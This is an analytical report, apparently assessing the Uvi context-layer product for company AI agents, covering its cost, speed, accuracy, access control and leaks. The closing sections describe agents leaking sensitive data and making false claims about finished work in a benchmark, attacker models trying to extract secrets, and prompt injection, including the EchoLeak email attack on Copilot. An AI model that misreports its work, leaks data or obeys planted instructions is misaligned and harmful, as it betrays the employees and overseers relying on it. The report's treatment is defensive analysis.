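Uvi's figures may also leave out the cost of preparing the store. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) includes that cost when it compares a memory store with a model that rereads the whole conversation each time. For a history of about 100,000 tokens, the store became cheaper after ten exchanges and was about 26% cheaper after 20. The published totals imply that building the store cost about 4.4 cents and each exchange then cost 0.13 cents, against 0.36 cents for rereading the history with caching. Building the store therefore made up about three-quarters of its total cost at the break-even point. However, an agent that searches doesn't read the whole history, so it would be harder for a store to beat on cost.

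Building the store from a company's chat and documents probably costs little. The 500 employees in the earlier example, who each write 1,000 words a day, produce about 667,000 tokens. Sonnet 5.5 could read these once for $1.33 a day and write records a tenth as long for another $0.67. Reading coding sessions would cost much more, at $40 a day if 100 engineers each produced 200,000 tokens of session text daily. The total is around $920 a month, or nine cents for each of 10,500 answers. This would nearly double the cost of Uvi's cheapest answers but preserve most of the claimed saving. A store that rereads old records to match names and mark outdated decisions would cost more.

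Company-built systems also have hidden costs. Tomer Mesika, Modus's chief technology officer, told Ynetnews that keeping a context layer current is harder than building one. An engineer who costs $150,000 a year and spends four days a week on this upkeep would use up the assumed $10,000 a month. Mesika sells the alternative, but his point is reasonable for a company that builds its own store. It applies much less to a company whose agents just search Slack and Jira.

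#### How much companies spend on tokens

Whether these figures matter to a buyer depends on the size of its AI bill. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that companies' spending on language models through APIs had reached $8.4 billion by mid-2025. That total doesn't show how much was spent on finding company context, which is the only part Uvi can reduce.

In *Introducing the Universal Context Layer*, Ding claims that AI is now a top expense at every enterprise and that most of the spending "goes to figuring out what you already know". Ding runs Merge, which sells its own context layer, and gives no figures for either claim. The first can hardly be true of every enterprise, since supermarkets and airlines spend far more on staff and supplies. The second would support Uvi's case if measurements confirmed it. A company can check its own share by counting the tokens its agents use before they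 start the actual work.

### Whether speed is becoming the bottleneck

Gilad Salinger, Uvi's chief executive, told The Next Web that companies now talk mainly about cost, but that as agents take on more complex work, "the real bottleneck becomes speed". But Uvi's own test shows a much larger advantage in cost than in speed.

The claim has some support. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents that search, points out that an agent often can't choose its next search until it has read the last result, so the delays add up. In the fixed sequence that Ferrazzi and colleagues tested, search took at most 5% of the time and calls to the language model took nearly all the rest. A faster search engine would therefore save little time, but a context layer that avoids several model calls could save a lot. OpenAI's data agent, which was much faster with its memory than without it, is an extreme example.

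Caching also reduces cost more than it reduces delay. In the PwC test, the best cache settings cut costs by 41% to 80% but shortened the wait before the model began replying by only 6% to 31%. Caching the entire conversation made GPT-4o 8.8% slower to begin its reply. If caching and price cuts keep reducing costs, delay may well become the more noticeable problem.

But companies have other ways to get faster answers. Fast mode makes Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times faster for twice the price, according to Anthropic. That could bring a company-built agent roughly level with Uvi on speed, though it would then cost about 16 times as much per answer as Uvi, up from eight. A cheaper method is to let the agent try several wordings in one search. In Microsoft's test, this reduced the average number of tool calls from 6.79 to 4.79, with similar results. *LatentRAG* (2026) describes a model that reasons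 and searches using its internal numbers instead of written text. This cut the delay by about 90% and performed about as well as existing methods, but companies that rent a model from Anthropic or OpenAI can't make this change to it.

How much speed matters also depends on who is waiting. Uvi hasn't published its response times in seconds, so "more than twice as long" could mean nine seconds instead of four, or three minutes instead of 80 seconds. An engineer talking with an agent would hardly notice the first difference, but the second would be annoying. Neither matters much for an agent that works overnight. The strongest case for Salinger's view is a long task with many lookups. If an agent needs 20 pieces of company context one after another and saves 30 seconds on each, it finishes ten minutes sooner, and any agents waiting for its work can start sooner too.

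### A fair test

A better test would start with about 200 questions that employees of one company have asked, with answers agreed on by the people who made the decisions. Someone other than Uvi should choose the questions. Some should be about the past few days, which favors direct search, and some about old decisions scattered across several tools, which favors a store. A few should have no answer in the records, since an agent can waste a lot of money searching for one.

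The test should then compare Uvi with the best agent the company's own engineers can build in, say, two weeks. That agent should have working caching, programs that trim search results, and a short file of company abbreviations. If the company already pays for Microsoft's Work IQ or Atlassian's Teamwork Graph, the test should include that too. Every system should use the same version of the same model and log in as the same employee, so that they all have the same access.

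The testers should record whether each answer was right, how many new, reread and output tokens it used, and how many seconds it took. They should publish the slowest response times as well as the typical ones, because a few five-minute waits can put people off a tool that usually responds in ten seconds. The most useful figure would be the full monthly cost per correct answer, including Uvi's fee, the cost of building and updating the store, and the engineers' time on the company-built agent.

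Lemonade, monday.com or Melio could run such a test on their own records. Agents often answer the same question differently, so the testers should ask each question three times. At the midpoints of Uvi's ranges, running 200 questions on both Uvi and one company-built agent would cost about $730 in model fees.

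## Whether stored company knowledge makes agents more accurate

Uvi has published figures for the cost and speed of its answers but not for how often they are right. Evidence on accuracy therefore has to come from tests of other systems, and those tests measure different things. At Harrow, the coding agent has to find the #payments thread about Paylark, answer correctly that Harrow dropped Paylark over slow refunds, and then do its job better by proposing a way to cut fees that doesn't bring the slow refunds back. An agent can find the thread and misread it, or read it correctly and still write bad code.

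### Tests built from workplace records

In 2025 Salesforce's AI researchers built HERB, a test of how well AI systems answer questions from a software company's records. The company is invented and has 530 employees and 30 products (Choubey, Peng and colleagues, *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data*, 2025). A language model wrote its records, following workflows that people had designed. The 39,190 items include 33,632 Slack messages, 3,562 pull requests (proposed changes to code), 400 documents and 321 meeting transcripts.

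The records contain answers to 815 of the questions, which cover the content of discussions, people, customers, and particular items such as a link. One question is which features a team discussed but never built, so the system has to compare Slack and meetings with the code. The best ordinary retrieval system scored 20.6 out of 100. A GPT-4o agent that could search repeatedly scored 33.0, although it tended to accept the first result it found.

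Newer models do much better. *Follow the Entities* (Jeong, Jauhar and colleagues, 2026) reran HERB's 238 questions about content on a smaller collection of 6,365 documents. GPT-5.5 scored 62.3 when it searched the files itself and 66.9 when the researchers gave it exactly the documents it needed. The best score on these questions in 2025 was 39.4, though the smaller collection and a different grader make the two years hard to compare. The gap of less than five points between GPT-5.5's two scores suggests that it found most of what it needed. The cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna scored 28 points lower when it had to search than when it was given the documents.

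Later tests have used larger or messier records. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) simulated a company with about 500,000 documents, including misfiled ones and near-duplicates with altered facts. Most of the researchers work for Onyx, an AI software company. The best system they tested, a keyword search that passed ten documents to GPT-5.4, found 68.4% of the needed documents and answered 68.8% of 500 questions correctly. It correctly answered only 40% of the questions that required every document in a group.

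*MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) added slides, charts and other images to the messages and documents of 30 simulated projects. Each model received the results of a single search. With ten records per question, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 83.3% of questions correctly when the answer was in one piece of text, but 27.5% when it was spread over several images. Uvi's published list of sources doesn't mention images, so Uvi might never store a decision recorded only in a photo of a whiteboard.

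The table compares these tests with SlackBench, in which Li, Mao and colleagues had agents search the exported history of a Slack workspace.

| Test | Records | Questions | Best overall result | Correct when the records held no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HERB (Choubey and colleagues) | 39,190 items | 1,514 | 33.0 out of 100, agent with GPT-4o | 6% to 64%, depending on the agent's model |
| EnterpriseRAG-Bench (Sun and colleagues) | About 500,000 documents | 500 | 68.8%, keyword search with GPT-5.4 | 100% for all three systems |
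| MMEnterprise-Bench (Lee and colleagues) | 7,140 records | 1,613 | 77.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol with 100 records | 63% to 87%, commercial models with 10 records |
| SlackBench (Li, Mao and colleagues) | About 3,000 messages, 14 code repositories, 9 documents | 140 | 80.3%, Gemini 4 Argon | 1% to 90%, depending on model and software |

### When the records hold no answer

A company's records often can't answer a question, and an agent should then say so. HERB includes 699 such questions. The agent identified 64% of them as unanswerable when it ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23% on GPT-4o and 6% on o4-mini. With no records at all, GPT-4o correctly declined to answer 89%. That is partly because a model with no information declines nearly everything, but it also means that loosely related records can lead a model to give a false answer.

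Newer results vary widely, mainly because the tests ask very different questions. All three systems that Sun and colleagues tested got a perfect score on questions about missing information, but there were only 20 such questions. SlackBench is harder because many of its 48 questions contain a false premise, and the agent also has to identify why it can't answer. Gemini 4 Argon scored 90%, the same as human researchers, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 75% and GPT-6 Astra 54%. On a quarter of these questions, GPT-6 Astra gave a specific answer before mentioning that the answer rested on a different premise.

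Somebody at Harrow might ask why the company stopped using Tidemark, although it never did. An agent that searches for the reason will find a thread about slow refunds that mentions Tidemark, and could easily offer that as the answer. A store of decision records might help, because it would contain a record of the decision to keep Tidemark and none of a decision to drop it. But a store can lack a record because its software missed the decision. When Yavin and colleagues tested their extraction on company documents, it missed a fifth of the claims. An agent that finds no record of a decision therefore can't safely conclude that the company never made it.

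### Prepared layers that help and ones that don't

Jeong and colleagues compared agents that search the original files with agents that also have a prepared layer to guide them, which is the most useful comparison for judging Uvi. They tested four GPT models on three sets of questions. Their own layer, CorpusMap, has a page for each person, project or product that appears in more than one document. At Harrow, Paylark's page would list "PL" as another name and link to the January plan, the Slack thread and ticket PAY-212.

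To build the map, a language model reads samples of the collection and identifies the kinds of things worth tracking. It then compares each name in the documents with a shared register and links it to an existing entry, adds a new entry, or leaves the name unresolved if the evidence is too weak. Leaving weak matches unresolved reduces the risk of confusing Paylark with a product lead. Each fact on a page has a tag identifying its source document, and the agent can still open every original.

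CorpusMap raised the overall score by 6.4 to 11.7 points, depending on the model, and reduced the text the agents read by 34% to 57%. On 80 EnterpriseRAG-Bench questions that each needed several documents, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of correct answers from 67% to 81%. The model did no better than with CorpusMap when the researchers gave it the right documents. The collection for those questions had only 2,819 documents, but the advantage persisted when the researchers added irrelevant ones.

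The researchers also tried four other layers: a summary page for each document, a page for each folder, a wiki that a model organised freely, and a tree of topics. They tested each with four models, and 13 of the 16 combinations of layer and model scored lower than an agent with no layer, even though the agents could have ignored the layer and searched the originals. The tree of topics did worst overall, cutting GPT-5.5's score from 66.1 to 45.5. It files each document mainly under one topic, which can separate records about the same project.

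A context layer can make an agent better or worse, depending on design choices that Uvi hasn't disclosed. CorpusMap does what Uvi says its own product does in connecting Slack, Jira and code, so its success is encouraging for Uvi. But CorpusMap doesn't extract decisions or reasons, so its success is little evidence for Uvi's more ambitious claim to do that. This kind of map may also be cheap to copy. One that GPT-5.6 Luna built for less than $75 raised GPT-5.5's score on the EnterpriseRAG-Bench questions from 65.6 to 73.6, and one that GPT-5.5 built for up to $4,732 raised it only three points further.

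### The security-agent experiment

Yavin and colleagues tested whether an agent with a store of company knowledge can make sound security decisions. They illustrate the problem with two storage folders, each flagged as publicly readable. One holds files for a website, so the warning is harmless. The other holds payment exports, but no public route reaches it, and somebody has formally accepted the risk because a supplier needs temporary access. The folders have identical settings, and only the company's documents explain the difference.

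The store contained the company's security policies, audit reports, results of simulated attacks, and an architecture document with diagrams. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and could search this store and query the live cloud system. It had 78 tasks of three kinds:

| Task | Number | Main score, from 0 to 1 | Found the right document section | Wrote an equivalent live query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
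| Is a problem in an old report still there? | 30 | 0.97 for noticing that the report was out of date | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Does a system comply with a policy? | 32 | 0.83 for a correct answer | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Does a system match the architecture document? | 16 | 0.86 for a correct answer | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The agent got half marks on the policy and architecture tasks if it reached the right verdict but cited the wrong document. Half of the systems in the policy tasks complied and half didn't, so the score of 0.83 is well above chance. The other two sets are weaker tests because every old report was out of date and every system matched the architecture document. They couldn't show whether an agent would raise false alarms about current reports or overlook a system that didn't match.

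The experiment can't measure how much the store improved the agent, because the agent was never tested without it. A useful test would compare it with an agent that opened the same policies directly. Testing an agent with no policies would have been nearly pointless, since nobody can check a system against a policy they haven't seen. The closest available before-and-after figure is from the team's earlier work, in which connected records raised correct answers by about 34% in relative terms. Those records covered accounts across different suppliers' systems, not human decisions.

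The team's comparison with Claude Code and Codex has a different limitation. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026) explains that the store in that test also contained ready-made security rules, such as patterns for tracing how an attacker could get from one system to another. Some of the store's lead over the coding agents may have come from these rules, which are expertise of a kind Uvi doesn't claim to supply.

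The most relevant result for Uvi is that the agent usually found the right document more reliably than it checked the live system. Harrow's agent could learn from stored knowledge that Paylark was slow in March, but it would still have to check how slow Paylark is in September. The corpus also included no tickets or chats, two of Uvi's main sources.

### Instruction files for coding agents

The strongest contrary evidence concerns instruction files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on 300 established programming tasks and 138 new ones. The new tasks came from 12 projects whose developers had already written such a file.

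Files written by a language model lowered the share of completed tasks by 0.5 percentage points on the established tasks and by 2 points on the new ones. Files written by developers raised it by 2.4 points. All of these differences could be due to chance. But the model-written files raised the average cost of a task by at least 20%, because the agents ran more tests and read more of the code.

The agents did follow the instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python software, they used it 1.6 times per task, and otherwise almost never. But project overviews didn't help them reach the relevant code sooner. An agent can discover a project's layout by looking at it, so describing the layout mostly adds text. A context layer that supplied code summaries would probably waste money in the same way.

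A store like Uvi's is supposed to select what each task needs, whereas the agent receives these files whole. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also tested a setup closer to a store, in which the agent could open notes organised by topic when it wanted. The table gives the share of runs in which the code passed hidden tests.

| Agent | No notes | Whole file every time | Notes on demand |
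|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

Selecting the notes made no clear difference either. But the study had only 15 tasks for Claude Code and 17 for Codex, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Khatri calculated that it would have detected even a 30-point improvement only 57% of the time.

Khatri's study of near misses is more informative than the averages. The agents mostly failed because they built something badly, not because they lacked a fact about the project. In one task, the software should have renewed a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. Khatri counts this as a lack of skill, but a recorded team preference for early renewal could have prevented it, so it isn't always clear whether an agent lacked skill or company knowledge.

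Claude Code did seem to benefit from one piece of local knowledge, a warning in a project's file that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Without the warning, it ran the full set 3.7 times per task on average. With notes available on demand, that fell to 1.7 times, and it finished about 24% sooner. This was an exploratory finding on five tasks, but a context layer should provide this kind of benefit by giving the agent facts it would otherwise discover only by wasting time.

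Neither study really tests Uvi's main claim. The researchers took their tasks from finished code changes, and Gloaguen and colleagues rewrote the descriptions to include precise specifications. In a real company, the agent may get only a ticket that reads "limit retries to 3". The hidden tests also checked whether the code worked, not whether it followed an earlier decision. An agent that moved Harrow's payments to Paylark could pass every test and still bring back the slow refunds.

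The results differ when the right action depends on a rule nobody could guess. In SAP's test with an imaginary company's purchasing rules, agents decided correctly more often with a store of those rules than with ordinary retrieval. Stored knowledge probably helps agents when company rules and past decisions determine the right result, and does little when the difficulty is programming. Harrow would probably get more help with choosing a payment provider than with writing the code that connects to it.

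### How much irrelevant text lowers accuracy

A store that selects well should also help by keeping irrelevant text away from the model. HERB allows a rough estimate of that benefit, because Choubey and colleagues tested several models on the same questions under three conditions. The model received only the records it needed, received everything about the product in question (about 16 times as much text), or worked as an agent that had to search the product's records itself.

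| Model | Only the needed records | All of the product's records | Agent searching those records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.8 | 76.6 | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9 | 58.7 | 34.8 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 38.8 | 43.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 70.1 | 18.2 | 35.3 |

Irrelevant text lowered every model's score, by 9 points for Gemini and 52 for Llama. But Gemini lost far more when it had to search, because the search missed records it needed. For a model that handles long texts well, leaving out a necessary record does more harm than including many unnecessary ones.

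These are old models, and the best current ones seem to tolerate even more irrelevant text. In the test by Lee and colleagues, answerable questions needed about two records on average. GPT-5.6 Sol still improved from 68.0% to 75.9% when given 100 records instead of 50, because the longer list was more likely to include the right ones. The much smaller Qwen3.5-2B fell from 25.0% to 22.2%. Extra text can also lead to false answers. Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised 87% of unanswerable questions with ten records and 75% with 50, although GPT-5.6 Sol improved on the same questions.

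This weakens one argument for a context layer. A 70-word passage uses few tokens and suits a small model, but a strong model may answer more accurately if it also gets the surrounding thread and a few records that may not be relevant. Uvi could offer both by giving a short answer first and more records on request, but it is unknown whether it does.

### Recovering why a decision was made

Software researchers call the reason behind a technical choice its design rationale. Recovering this rationale is the hardest part of what Uvi promises, and none of the scores above measures that separately. The difficulty depends on whether the company's records contain the reason, only clues to it, or neither.

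#### Reasons that somebody wrote down

According to Harrow's Slack thread, Paylark held test refunds for nine days. A system only has to find that statement and connect it to the right decision. But a knowledge store can lose the nine-day figure if its software summarises the thread before anyone knows which details will matter.

*Mem++* (2026) describes a company memory that avoids this by keeping the original material and selecting what is relevant only when someone asks a question. Its developers tested it on OrgMemBench, a set of questions about records that many people wrote independently. Some questions ask for chains of justification, in which one decision rests on another. Memory systems designed for conversations with one person did much worse on this test than on their usual ones, and *Mem++* outperformed all of them. The test also covers dates and contradictions, so the drop can't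 be attributed to the justification questions alone. Still, a product that only adapted a chat memory for company use would be a poor choice.

Keeping everything makes each question take more work to answer, so a prepared store saves less of the work it is supposed to save. A reasonable compromise is to store a short record of each decision and let the agent open the whole thread when the reason for the decision matters. This works only while the thread exists and the agent can still read it.

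#### Reasons inferred afterwards

Suppose Levi and Haddad had settled the matter by phone. The records would contain a 27 February support ticket about a late refund, a 1 March notice that Paylark was raising its fees, and a 9 March code change removing Paylark. A model could infer that Harrow left because of either the refunds or the fees. Both explanations fit the dates, and a fluent summary of either would sound convincing.

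Models make mistakes of this kind even with good evidence. Choubey and colleagues examined 50 questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash got wrong although it had all the records it needed, and found that 32 of the errors came from faulty reasoning. It often assumed that people who discussed an earlier version of a product had worked on it. Li, Mao and colleagues found that agents sometimes named the person who sent the most messages as a project's main contributor, when someone else had done the harder work of designing it.

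Agents can infer things well when there are many clues. The best agents in SlackBench were good at identifying people's habits, such as avoiding work. But the researchers had planted signs of those habits throughout long conversations, whereas a single decision may leave only two or three clues.

An inferred reason is still useful if the agent presents it as a guess, but a store can save the guess in the same form as a quoted reason. Suppose an agent concludes in September that Harrow left Paylark over fees, and the store keeps this as a fact. When Paylark cuts its fees in November, another agent could recommend going back, and Harrow would again have slow refunds. A store should therefore record the evidence for each reason and whether a person stated it or a model inferred it. Uvi hasn't said whether its software makes this distinction.

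#### Reasons that nobody recorded

If the reason for a decision left no trace in the company's records, no software can recover it. An agent should then say that the records don't explain the decision. Judging by scores on unanswerable questions, some current models would probably do this much more reliably than others. A store of company knowledge can still help by naming the people who made the decision. Referring an employee to them is better than inventing an explanation, at least while they still work at the company.

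Before buying Uvi, a company could measure how many of the reasons behind its past decisions the product might recover. It could pick 50 decisions from the past year, ask the people involved for the real reasons, and have someone search the records thoroughly for each reason. If only 30 of the reasons appear in writing, no context layer can reliably explain more than 30 of the decisions. The exercise would take a few days and also show which teams rarely write down their reasons.

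### Outdated and conflicting records

Old records cause errors because they usually look as authoritative as new ones. Kirchdorfer and colleagues warn that agents that retrieve different passages may rely on different versions of a rule. At Harrow, one agent could read the January plan while another read the March thread, and they would make opposite recommendations on the same day.

Agents also mistake plans for results. In SlackBench, some of them treated to-do lists and outlines as proof that people had finished the work. One question was about a research paper section that the team had proposed but never written, and an agent could answer by inventing its contents from related files. An agent that found only Harrow's plan to move UK orders to Paylark in April might likewise report in September that UK orders already go through Paylark.

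Lee and colleagues tested conflicts more systematically. Their simulated teams correct figures and move deadlines, but the old versions stay in the records, as they do in most companies. With ten records per question, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 36% of questions about conflicts between sources and 33% of questions about changes over time. With 50 records, it scored 55% and 56%. The improvement suggests many errors came from missing one side of the conflict, not from misjudging it.

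The newest record isn't always the right one either. In one example, a team moved a deadline from 1 September to 2 September. The model correctly gave the current deadline, but it gave the same date when asked for the previous one. Someone at Harrow reviewing an old budget may need to know which provider the company planned to use in February, which was Paylark. A store that dates its records and keeps old decisions should handle such questions better than one that overwrites them.

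The security agent's much better score of 0.97 for spotting outdated reports came on an easier task. Each question named the system to check, and that system's live settings gave the answer. Most business decisions have no live setting to check. Harrow's code shows that Paylark is gone, for example, but no setting shows whether Levi still objects to it.

A prepared store can also become outdated. Jeong and colleagues added documents to CorpusMap in stages and found that answers about the new documents improved once the map included them, even though the agent could already search the originals. An agent with a prepared store may therefore do worse on this week's decisions than on last year's until the next update. Uvi hasn't reported how soon a new Slack message reaches its store.

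### What source links can and can't fix

Uvi attaches the original source to each answer, which makes some errors easy to catch. If an answer claims that Paylark held refunds for 19 days, anyone who opens the linked thread will see that it was nine. If the store has saved a guess about fees as a fact, the source won't support it. An engineer can also read the source to judge whether a remark was a firm decision or a complaint.

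An agent can attach a link that doesn't support its answer. *DRBench* (2025), a test of longer research tasks on company records, found that agents often cited irrelevant evidence. In the security experiment, about one in seven policy answers added a requirement that wasn't in the agent's sources. A second model could check that each linked passage supports the claim before anyone sees the answer, though this would add cost and delay.

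A link to a source also doesn't show what the source leaves out. The January plan is a genuine Harrow document, so a reader who opens it will find nothing suspicious. But an answer that quotes it accurately would still be wrong, because the decision to drop Paylark is recorded elsewhere. To catch this kind of error, the store would have to show the date of each source and point out any later record on the same subject, which it can do only if it has already connected the two.

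## Access rights, data leaks and planted instructions

According to Stanciuc, Uvi says employees see only information they already have access to. This is the right rule, but it is hard to enforce in a product that reads private channels and restricted pages on everyone's behalf. To answer Dana Levi's questions, a context layer at Harrow has to hold information most staff aren't allowed to read, and it has to keep that information out of every answer it gives them.

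### Copying and checking access rights

The store has to copy each tool's access rights along with its text, and those rights can be complicated. A Confluence page can inherit restrictions from the page above it, and Jira can hide one ticket inside a project that everybody can open. Many rules name groups instead of people, so the store also needs a current list of each group's members.

A filter can't enforce access rights on text that a connector brings in without its list of readers. *Context Kubernetes* (Mouzouni, 2026) describes a prototype for controlling which company knowledge reaches which agent. An early version of its connector for code repositories left out the permitted roles, and material leaked from one department to another until a test caught the mistake. A safer design would treat any item without a list of readers as closed to everyone.

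Copied rights also go out of date. Suppose the store refreshes them every night, and at 9 a.m. Harrow removes Omar Haddad from a channel about planned redundancies. Haddad could keep getting answers from that channel all day. Checking the current membership in Slack for every record the store considers, each time someone asks a question, would be slow. A reasonable compromise is to shortlist records using the copied rights, then check current access only for the three or four sources behind the answer. Mouzouni's design also applies changes to sessions already in progress, and it refuses all requests if the part that checks permissions stops working.

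The check has to come before any text reaches the model, because models don't reliably follow rules about what to keep from whom, even though it would be easier to give them everything along with such rules. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) cites an earlier test, OrgAccess, in which even GPT-4.1 did poorly when several access rules applied at once. Special training helps but still leaves errors. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025), models that enforced the rules while writing an answer were about 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate than models that only decided whether to allow the request. An ordinary program that compares Noa Stern's name with a list doesn't have this problem if the list is right. Level Agency's server already works this way.

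### Summaries that mix public and private sources

Suppose #payments is a private channel with 12 members, not including Stern, and all 200 of Harrow's employees can open ticket PAY-212. The store holds a one-line summary: Levi removed Paylark from the checkout because it held test refunds for nine days. The ticket records the removal, but the reason appears only in the #payments thread.

The store could restrict the summary to people who may read both sources:

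readers of the summary = readers of the ticket ∩ readers of the thread

The symbol ∩ stands for the people who are in both groups, here the 12 members of #payments. This rule is safe and easy to compute, but the group shrinks as the summary draws on more sources. If the summary also used a finance page open to 20 people, and three of them were in #payments, only those three could read it. Stern would see none of the summary, not even the removal, which she could have read about in the ticket.

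A blunter choice is to hide every summary that draws on a private source. This rule is hard to get wrong, but Levi would lose a summary of her own decision. Uvi would also lose some of its most valuable material, because people often explain themselves most frankly in private channels.

The store could also write a new summary for each reader from the sources that person can open. Stern would learn that Levi removed Paylark, and Levi would also see why. This requires an extra model call and loses some of the consistency of a shared store. A partial answer can also mislead. If Stern's agent sees no reason for the removal, it may well propose going back to Paylark.

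An agent sometimes has to rewrite private material for a wider audience because leaving out a source isn't enough. *APPA* (2026) includes a task in which an agent must send a supervisor a summary of a whistleblower's complaint without revealing the whistleblower's identity. Removing the name would not protect the whistleblower if only one person had attended the meeting the complaint describes.

The most practical design is probably to keep a small record for each source, with its own list of readers, and combine only the records that the person asking a question is allowed to read. The links between records need lists of readers too. Mouzouni warns that an agent may infer restricted information from what is missing from an answer. Telling Stern that a private record explains the decision and that she should ask Levi would help her, but the same hint about a redundancy plan would reveal the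 secret.

When two sources contain the same claim, however, a reader needs access to only one of them. If Harrow's meeting notes are open to all staff and also mention the nine-day refunds, all staff may see the claim. Yavin and colleagues' system merges repeated claims into one record, so a store built that way has to record whether each source supports the whole claim or only part of it. An error will either hide the claim from people who are allowed to see it or reveal it to people who aren't.

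### What happens to deleted messages

If Levi deletes her message about Paylark, Slack removes it, but the store's record of the nine days may remain, along with the message's embedding, any saved answers that used the message, and notes that agents made for themselves. To delete all of these, the store has to record the source of each one. It also has to detect the deletion in Slack, which a connector that only checks for new messages would miss.

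Mouzouni tested a system without such checks in four situations at an invented consulting firm. In two of the four queries, the system returned material that should have been gone, such as information about a client who had left. It also described the same project as both "on track" and "at risk". With the checks on, it blocked the old material and used the newest of the conflicting reports. The prototype detected stale material in 0.65 milliseconds, but only once the check had started. The sample settings let most material reach 24 hours before the system marks it as stale, so in practice the schedule matters far more than the detection speed.

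Mouzouni points out that US courts can require a company to preserve and hand over stored knowledge of this kind. A customer therefore needs to be able to delete a record on request and to block its deletion during a lawsuit.

### Results from Context Kubernetes

Context Kubernetes is named after Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many computers. The main rule in Context Kubernetes is that an agent must always have fewer rights than the employee it works for. Agents can read permitted material and draft documents without approval. To send an internal message, an agent needs the employee's approval, which the employee gives in the agent's own window. Signing a contract requires approval through a separate channel that the agent can't read or write to, such as an app on the employee's phone. Agents can't take some actions at all, such as dismissing an employee.

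Mouzouni compared four setups on 200 queries and five attempted misuses:

| Setup | Leaks | Leak rate | Irrelevant results | Misuses blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 375 | 26.5% | 80.9% | 0 of 5 |
| Search, then filter by access rights | 0 | 0% | 82.8% | 4 of 5 |
| Send query to likely departments, apply employee's rights | 295 | 20.9% | 64.0% | 4 of 5 |
| Full Context Kubernetes | 307 | 20.9% | 64.0% | 5 of 5 |

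The simple filter had by far the fewest leaks. Mouzouni's abstract nevertheless reports "zero unauthorized context deliveries" for the full system, a result from a separate test with only seven cases. Mouzouni attributes the 307 leaks to a feature that lets departments share information on request, but also argues that sending a query to the wrong department can't cause a leak, because the permission check comes afterwards. Yet leaks fell to 161 when a language model chose the departments, which is hard to reconcile with that argument. Either the count includes material that the agents were entitled to see, or the check let some unauthorized material through.

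The full system's only advantage in blocking misuse was that it stopped an agent from emailing confidential prices. It did this by requiring separate approval for the email, not by recognising the prices, so it would have held up a harmless email too. A simple filter with the same approval step would presumably have leaked nothing and blocked all five misuses, but Mouzouni didn't test this. The firm in the test had ten employees and 12 files, and Mouzouni designed both the system and the experiments. The results are good evidence for filtering by access rights but much weaker evidence for the rest of the design.

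### When an agent tells the wrong person

An access check determines what an agent may read for an employee, but not whom the agent tells. Levi's agent is allowed to read that Harrow has decided to stay with Tidemark. If it mentions this in an email asking Tidemark's sales team for a discount, Harrow loses its bargaining position even though no one broke an access rule.

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 125 invented office tasks of this kind. In each task, the agent could find four facts that the recipient needed and four that the recipient shouldn't get. DeepSeek-R1 revealed at least one sensitive fact in 15.8% of tasks, the lowest rate, and Grok-3 did so in 50.9%, the highest. But DeepSeek-R1 also passed on only 53% of the facts that the recipient needed.

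GPT-5 shared 93% of the needed facts and revealed something sensitive in 28% of tasks. Instructing it to withhold sensitive information reduced leaks to 21% of tasks, but also reduced the share of needed facts it provided to 81%. When the user pointed the agent to particular sources without checking them for sensitive material, the rate of sensitive disclosures nearly doubled. Every task was designed to provoke a leak, so these rates are weak evidence of how often agents leak in ordinary work. The models also date from 2024 and 2025.

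Newer models still make such mistakes. Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, ran 19 current models on 41 tasks in simulated versions of Slack, Jira, Confluence and seven other business products. In 249 of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, or 11%, the agent tried to send sensitive data to the wrong audience. The four best models committed some kind of misconduct, such as making false claims about finished work, in 22% to 24% of their runs. The test uses a product that Eon sells. Most of the agents' instructions contained nothing about safety, so a company that sets clear rules may see better results.

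Agents do much better when somebody openly asks for a secret. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), other language models try to extract protected information from agents over several turns. In four office scenarios, including a compliance assistant and an assistant that answers questions about code history, the attackers succeeded in only 4 of 180 attempts against Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini. A model can recognise a suspicious request more easily than it can notice that one line in a helpful email should have stayed private.

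A context layer can reduce this risk by sending the agent only what the task requires. The 70-word passage about Paylark contains fewer secrets than the whole #payments channel. But the store would also have to choose what to send based on who will read the result, and Stanciuc doesn't report whether Uvi's does.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text planted in material that an agent reads, so that the agent treats it as an instruction. A model receives its instructions and this material as one stream of text and can mistake one for the other. Outsiders can often add to the material, for example by sending an email or commenting on a support ticket.

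In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a serious flaw of this kind in the workplace assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider could email an employee instructions meant for Copilot. If the employee later asked Copilot a related question, it could read the email together with company files and send some of the files' contents to the outsider, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said that no customers had been affected.

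A context layer could spread planted text more widely. An agent that searches directly sees the text only if its search finds it. A store may turn the text into a record and supply it to every agent that asks about the subject, for as long as the record lasts. Extraction might remove a planted instruction, because it selects decisions and reasons, but it might also turn a false statement into something that looks like company knowledge.

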